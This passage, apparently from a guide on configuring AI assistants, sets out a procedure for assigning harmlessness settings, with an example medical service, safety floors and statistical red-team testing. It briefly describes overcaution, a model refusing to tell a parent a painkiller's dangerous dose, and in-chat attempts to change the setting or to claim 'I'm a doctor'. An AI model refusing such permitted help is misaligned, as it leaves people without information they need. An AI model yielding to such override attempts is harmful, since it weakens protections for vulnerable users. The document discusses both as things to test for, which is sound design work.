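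Numeric settings are easier to test than written rules, because a developer can test the model across the full range of values. The effect of a written rule depends on how the model interprets it, and publishing the rule doesn't show that the model obeys it. A developer can combine the two, using written rules to set the minimum level of harmlessness and who may change the setting, and numbers to adjust behavior within those limits.

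### A procedure for assigning the settings

1. **List the objectives, and split harmlessness into parts.** Rudeness, risky advice and help with violence need separate entries.
2. **Write down who bears the cost of each one**, both when the setting is too low and when it is too high.
3. **Set a floor** wherever a low setting could seriously harm other people, or users who can't reasonably accept the risk, such as children or someone in crisis. Describe the forbidden content in words, and check each reply for it separately from the control.
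4. **Assign the remaining range.** The developer gives the business customer a range, and the customer gives users part of it. Nobody can hand on more than they received.
5. **Test the floor at every setting**, including combinations with the other controls.

Suppose a company offers medical information to the public and, through a separate interface, to clinicians whose registration it has checked. It might assign the settings as follows, where caution is rated from 0 to 10 on a scale invented for this example.

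| Objective | Who bears the cost | Who sets it | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading level, length | User | User | Any |
| Caution (warnings, advice to see a doctor) | User and anyone in their care | Company sets the range, user chooses within it | 5 to 8 |
| Detail on prescribing | Patients | Company | General for the public, full for clinicians |
| Accuracy | Patients | Nobody | Always as high as possible |
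| Help with self-harm | User, possibly in crisis | Developer | None; the reply offers support |
| Help with poisoning someone or making illegal drugs | Other people | Developer | None |

The caution range needs an upper limit as well as a lower one. A model set to 10 might refuse to say how much of a common painkiller is dangerous, which a parent may urgently need to know. The lower limit also has to specify acts, because subjects are too broad. Si and colleagues contrast a question about how morphine works in pain management with one about making fentanyl at home. A rule about opioids in general would either block both questions or risk allowing both.

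Clinicians get their extra detail through the interface they log in to, so a member of the public who types "I'm a doctor" gets the same reply as before. Si and colleagues also want organisations to audit custom policies, particularly in healthcare, so the company should record who changed each range and why.

To test the floor, the company could send 300 dangerous requests at each caution level from 5 to 8, through both interfaces. If none of the 300 gets a harmful reply, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 1%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 requests without a failure. The company should choose the number of test requests according to how much harm a failure could cause, since a 1% failure rate on 10,000 dangerous requests a year would mean 100 harmful replies.

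It should also compare failures across levels. One failure at level 8 and twelve at level 5 would suggest that the caution setting is weakening the floor, even if the average looks acceptable. Some test requests should be attempts to change the setting from inside the chat, by typing a new number or pasting a document that contains one. Others should be safe questions about the same drugs, to catch over-refusal.
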